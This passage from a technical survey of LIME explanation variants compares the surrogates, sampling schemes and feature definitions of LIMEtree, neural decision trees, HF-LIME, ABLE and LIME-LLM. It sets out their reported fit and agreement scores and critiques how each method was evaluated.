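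Trees are harder to read than coefficients. In a pilot study, eight people used LIMEtree and LIME to judge how one object in a picture affected the classifier's confidence in another. They answered 25% more questions correctly with LIMEtree, but all of them found the trees difficult or very difficult to use and LIME easy or very easy. Each picture had three segments, so a tree with three levels could list all eight possible versions of it. With six classes, such a tree contains up to 48 probabilities, compared with 18 LIME coefficients. Sokol and Flach therefore want software to answer users' questions from the tree instead of showing them the tree.

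### Soft splits for tables

An ordinary tree's prediction jumps at each split. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* uses a smoother surrogate. The method first fits an ordinary tree to the copies and converts it into a small neural network with the same splits. It then replaces each yes-or-no decision with

$$\tanh\bigl(\gamma\,(x_j - \alpha)\bigr)$$

where $x_j$ is the value in column $j$, $\alpha$ is the threshold and $\gamma$ sets the sharpness of the split. An ordinary split gives −1 on one side and +1 on the other, while this one moves gradually between them. Training then adjusts the splits and leaf values to reduce the weighted squared error.

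The paper explains a neural network with four hidden layers on eight tabular datasets. The table shows the fit scores on five of them and the stability of the explanations between runs.

| Data | Line: fit | Tree: fit | Neural tree: fit | Line: stability | Neural tree: stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 | 0.999 | 0.973 |
| Iris | 0.554 | 0.777 | 0.860 | 0.994 | 0.943 |
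| Digits | 0.243 | 0.440 | 0.577 | 0.980 | 0.816 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Ames Housing | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 | 0.998 | 0.990 |

Across all eight datasets, the average fit score is 0.51 for lines, 0.60 for trees and 0.75 for neural trees. But a more flexible surrogate does not always fit better. On Ames Housing, the line clearly fits best, probably because the network's response there was close to additive. On Diabetes, too, the ordinary tree fits much worse than the line.

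Part of the neural tree's lead could be due to overfitting. A neural tree can fit accidental patterns more easily than a line can, and the paper defines the score on copies around the explained row without requiring that they differ from the copies used for fitting. The drop in stability on Digits is consistent with overfitting. The paper argues that more variation between runs raises the chance of finding the most faithful explanation, but a user who runs the method once cannot tell whether that run found it.

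According to a theorem in the paper, the neural tree's gradient, which can serve as the explanation, changes continuously with the input. The theorem applies to a single fitted surrogate, but LIME fits a new one for every row, so two similar rows can still receive different explanations. On four of the eight datasets, neural trees gave neighbouring rows less similar explanations than linear surrogates did.

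Soft splits also make the rules less exact. The experiments set $\gamma$ to 1, so if a column runs from 0 to 1, a soft split gives 0.10 at the start of training for a value 0.1 above the threshold, while an ordinary split would give 1. Several leaves contribute to the prediction, so a single path from the root to a leaf no longer explains it. The paper leaves images and text to future work. The gradual transition would be of little use for them, because a word or segment is either on or off.

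### Sampling around a table row

Other methods for tables change where the copies come from. LEMON, which Collaris and colleagues introduced in 2023, draws them around the explained row in the proportions that the kernel asks for, instead of weighting them afterwards. As Shrestha and colleagues describe it, LEMON picks a random direction and then a distance $r$ from the distribution

$$F(r) = \frac{\int_0^r K(s)\,s^{n-1}\,ds}{\int_0^{r_{\max}} K(s)\,s^{n-1}\,ds}$$

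where $K$ is the kernel and $n$ is the number of columns. The factor $s^{n-1}$ is needed because there is more space at larger distances. With LIME's Gaussian kernel, this amounts to adding normal noise to every column, with a standard deviation equal to the kernel width. Every copy then counts equally in the fit.

HF-LIME, Shrestha and colleagues' method, keeps this sampling but replaces the linear model with multivariate adaptive regression splines (MARS). MARS adds up terms such as $(x-t)_+$, which is zero below a threshold $t$ and rises linearly above it. The surrogate can therefore bend, and products of these terms can represent interactions.

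LEMON uses the same copies as HF-LIME and the same type of surrogate as LIME, so comparing the three methods helps separate the effect of the sampling from that of the surrogate. The table gives each method's typical error on new copies at a kernel width of 0.5.

| Data | Black-box model | LIME | LEMON | HF-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | Random forest | 0.185 | 0.082 | 0.030 |
| Wine | Neural network | 0.219 | 0.142 | 0.051 |
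| Credit | Random forest | 0.205 | 0.095 | 0.049 |
| Credit | Neural network | 0.258 | 0.152 | 0.140 |
| Liver | Random forest | 0.122 | 0.088 | 0.060 |
| Liver | Neural network | 0.316 | 0.267 | 0.199 |

Across all datasets, models and widths, LEMON's error was on average 47% lower than LIME's, and HF-LIME's was 32% lower than LEMON's. The second figure is good evidence that the splines help, because both methods were fitted to the same kind of copies and tested on new ones. The benefit depends on the model. At this width, the splines nearly halve the error for the credit forest but barely change it for the credit network. They can also increase the error, as they did for a neural network on the breast cancer data at the default width (0.287 for HF-LIME, compared with 0.228 for LEMON).

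The 47% is harder to interpret, because the test copies came from the distribution that LEMON and HF-LIME use for fitting. This distribution is very wide at LIME's default width, which is 2.7 for the 13 columns of the wine data. If the columns are standardised, each value typically moves by 2.7 standard deviations. Many copies lie outside the range of the data, so LIME's line must be extrapolated there, and its typical error reached 0.985 in one setting. The narrower widths are a better test of local fit.

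HF-LIME computes a column's importance by combining the coefficients of all terms that contain it, which discards much of the information the splines add. For example, $|x|$ equals $(x)_+ + (-x)_+$, where each term has a coefficient of 1. Adding the coefficients gives an importance of 2 everywhere, although increasing $x$ raises the output when $x$ is positive and lowers it when $x$ is negative. A plot of the fitted curve would show this difference.

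Shrestha and colleagues tested HF-LIME only on tables. Its continuous distances have no direct equivalent for whole words, and a spline fits a single 0/1 feature no better than a line does, because the feature has only two values. On text and images with on/off features, HF-LIME's surrogate could improve the fit only through its interaction terms.

### Fitting the border between classes

*ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the border where the predicted class changes. The method starts from 150 rows close to the explained one and, for each, searches for a pair of nearly identical rows that the classifier places in different classes. It then fits a logistic regression to the classes of these pairs. The coefficients describe which changes would move the row across the nearby border, whereas LIME's describe how the probability varies over the neighbourhood.

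Khadka and colleagues compared the methods on six tabular datasets, with three neural networks per dataset. The average fit score was 0.906 for the best version of ABLE and 0.502 for LIME. Some version of ABLE came first for 16 of the 18 networks. Three of the four versions use the network's gradients, so they do not treat it strictly as a black box. The fourth, which only queries the network, averaged 0.831.

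Each method was scored on copies from its own neighbourhood, so these averages do not show that ABLE would fit LIME's neighbourhood better. ABLE's test copies lie within a distance of 0.2 in standardised units. In a table with 30 columns, each value therefore moves by only about 0.04 standard deviations, and almost any smooth model is close to linear over such a small region. Increasing the radius to 1 lowered ABLE's fit score, averaged over the four versions, only from 0.908 to 0.890, but LIME's copies spread much further.

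The high scores are also surprising because training a surrogate on class labels does not make it match the network's probabilities as closely as such scores require. If the network's outputs near a row are spread evenly between 0.97 and 0.98, a surrogate that is consistently 0.01 too high has a fit score of −11. Scoring LIME and ABLE on the same copies would show to what extent the result holds.

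ABLE's explanations were slightly more stable under small changes to the row. The top five columns before and after such a change overlapped by 0.90 to 0.93 on average for ABLE's four versions, compared with 0.88 for LIME and 0.90 for GLIME. A typical explanation took 0.1 to 4 seconds, depending on the version and the network.

Khadka and colleagues leave images and text to future work. Categorical columns in tables are already a problem, because the method codes categories as numbers and then adds noise. All 22 columns of the mushroom data are categorical, so the nearby rows it generates contain values between two categories, which no real mushroom has.

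### Replacement text from a language model

For text, researchers have mainly tried to avoid the broken sentences that deleting words produces. SS-LIME, one of the two text methods in the survey, replaces words with similar ones. Newer methods use a language model to write the copies. LLiMe (2025) uses one to paraphrase the whole sentence, which can change several words and their order at once, so the surrogate cannot isolate the change that affected the output.

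*LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) selects the words to replace, keeps all the others exactly as they are and has the language model fill the gaps. The new words should preserve the predicted class in half of the copies and push the prediction towards another class in the rest. Twenty copies, all from one request to the language model, are enough for an explanation. A linear surrogate then fits the classifier's outputs, with weights that combine word overlap and similarity of meaning.

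Fluent replacements solve one problem, but the encoding of text is then no longer one-to-one and loses information, as binning does in tables. When LIME deletes "terrible", a 0 for that word always means it was deleted. When a language model replaces the word, a 0 could mean "tedious" or "wonderful", so the same zeros and ones can stand for texts with very different classifier outputs.

Suppose a classifier gives "The film was terrible" a probability of 0.95 for the negative class. Replacements that preserve the class also give 0.95, and those meant to change it give 0.05. If the copies without "terrible" are split evenly between the two kinds, their average is 0.5, and the coefficient of "terrible" is 0.45. If half of all copies also keep "terrible", no surrogate on this feature alone can have a fit score above 1/3. The coefficient would be 0.9 with only class-changing replacements and 0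 with only class-preserving ones, so it depends on the instructions to the language model as well as on the classifier.

Mihaila and colleagues tested whether explanations of a BERT classifier agreed with people, but did not report a fit score. They used 50 texts each from a sentiment dataset (SST-2), a toxic-language dataset (HateXplain) and a grammar dataset (CoLA). Annotators had marked the words that justified each label. The agreement score is the probability that a marked word ranks above an unmarked one, so random rankings score 0.5.

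| Method | Sentiment | Toxic language | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| Partition SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

The paper concludes that LIME-LLM improves on LIME by 34% to 135%. But LIME's scores for toxic language and grammar are far below chance, which random noise would not produce. Reversing its rankings would give 0.664 and 0.745, both higher than LIME-LLM's scores. LIME may have been explaining the wrong class. Its package explains class 1 unless the user chooses another, and the paper reports using default parameters. In the usual numbering for CoLA, the grammar dataset, class 1 is "acceptable", but all 50 test sentences were unacceptable. In the sentiment data, which has equal numbers of positive and negative texts, the same error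 would give a score near 0.5, which matches the paper's result. Until someone checks this, LIME-LLM's small to moderate lead over integrated gradients is more informative than its lead over LIME.

Agreement with human judgement is also a doubtful test of this method. LIME-LLM tends to replace words that already seem likely to matter, such as strong sentiment words. This could bring its explanations closer to human judgement even where the classifier relies on something else.

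The language model also affects the results. With GPT-4.1 instead of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the sentiment score fell from 0.681 to 0.578. LLiMe failed to produce valid explanations for 86% of the toxic texts, and Mihaila and colleagues suspect that safety filters blocked the paraphrases. They tested only short texts, so it is unknown whether 20 copies would be enough for a review with hundreds of words.

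For tables, several methods in the survey use other generators for the same purpose. ALIME draws copies with an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct the data, and GMM-LIME uses a mixture of normal distributions. Realistic rows reduce the number of off-distribution inputs, but columns that always change together remain hard to separate. For images, a generator could fill all segments once in advance, and every copy could reuse those fills. This would keep the encoding one-to-one, which would not be the case if the generator made a new fill for each copy.

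### Features that match what the model uses

When a linear model fits poorly because of how the features are defined, changing them may make it fit well. For example, when segment borders split a detector's target, merging the pieces restores a perfect fit. Sokol and Flach let users merge segments or draw their own, and recommend that each segment show something meaningful, such as a dog's ears or the background. A segment's parts need not touch.

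DSEG-LIME automates this step. According to the survey, it outlines the objects in a picture with segmentation models such as Segment Anything and arranges the segments in a hierarchy, so a user can start with a whole object and then look at its parts. Meaningful outlines make an explanation easier to read, but the classifier may not use the same objects. If it relies on a texture shared by the dog and the carpet, dividing the picture into those two objects will hide this.

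Coarser features also make a high score easier to reach. If one segment covers the whole picture, there are only two possible copies, and a line fits both perfectly whatever the classifier does. A comparison of segmentations should therefore include the number of segments as well as the fit.

Treating the phrase "not good" as one feature makes the surrogate fit exactly, but the reader can no longer see how "good" behaves on its own. Anchors, a later method by Ribeiro and colleagues, keeps the words separate and gives the user a rule instead of coefficients, such as that "not" and "good" together indicate negative sentiment.

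For tables, the equivalent fix is to choose bins that suit the model and the explained row. For the earlier model $f(x) = x$ and a value of 0.4, replacing the quartiles with a single boundary at 0.5 raises the fit score from 0.0625 to 0.75, and the surrogate is still a line fitted to one on/off feature. Users can set the boundaries by hand or find them by fitting a tree to the raw values. Boundaries chosen for one row may be poor for another, so coefficients from different rows are no longer directly comparable.

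### What each comparison kept constant

A higher fit score can mean that the surrogate describes the model better, that the surrogate is more flexible, or that the neighbourhood is easier to fit. How well an experiment separates these causes depends on which perturbed copies of the input it uses for scoring.

| Method | What it changes | Tested on | Basis of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIMEtree | Surrogate | Images | Every on/off combination, the same for all methods |
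| Neural decision trees | Surrogate | Tables | Copies around the row, possibly including those used for fitting |
| HF-LIME | Copies and surrogate | Tables | New copies, the same for all methods |
| ABLE | Copies and surrogate | Tables | New copies, different for each method |
| LIME-LLM | Copies and weights | Text | Words that people marked |

The evidence of a closer fit is strongest for LIMEtree and HF-LIME, which both use surrogates more flexible than a linear model. The HF-LIME experiment did not test splines fitted to LIME's own perturbed copies of the input, so it doesn't show whether the new sampling is still needed when the surrogate is nonlinear.

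Independent checks are difficult because half of the variants in the survey have no public code. According to the survey, many papers also compare a new method only with the original LIME. S-LIME was tested on a black-box model whose important features were known in advance, but none of the scores in the table comes from that kind of test.
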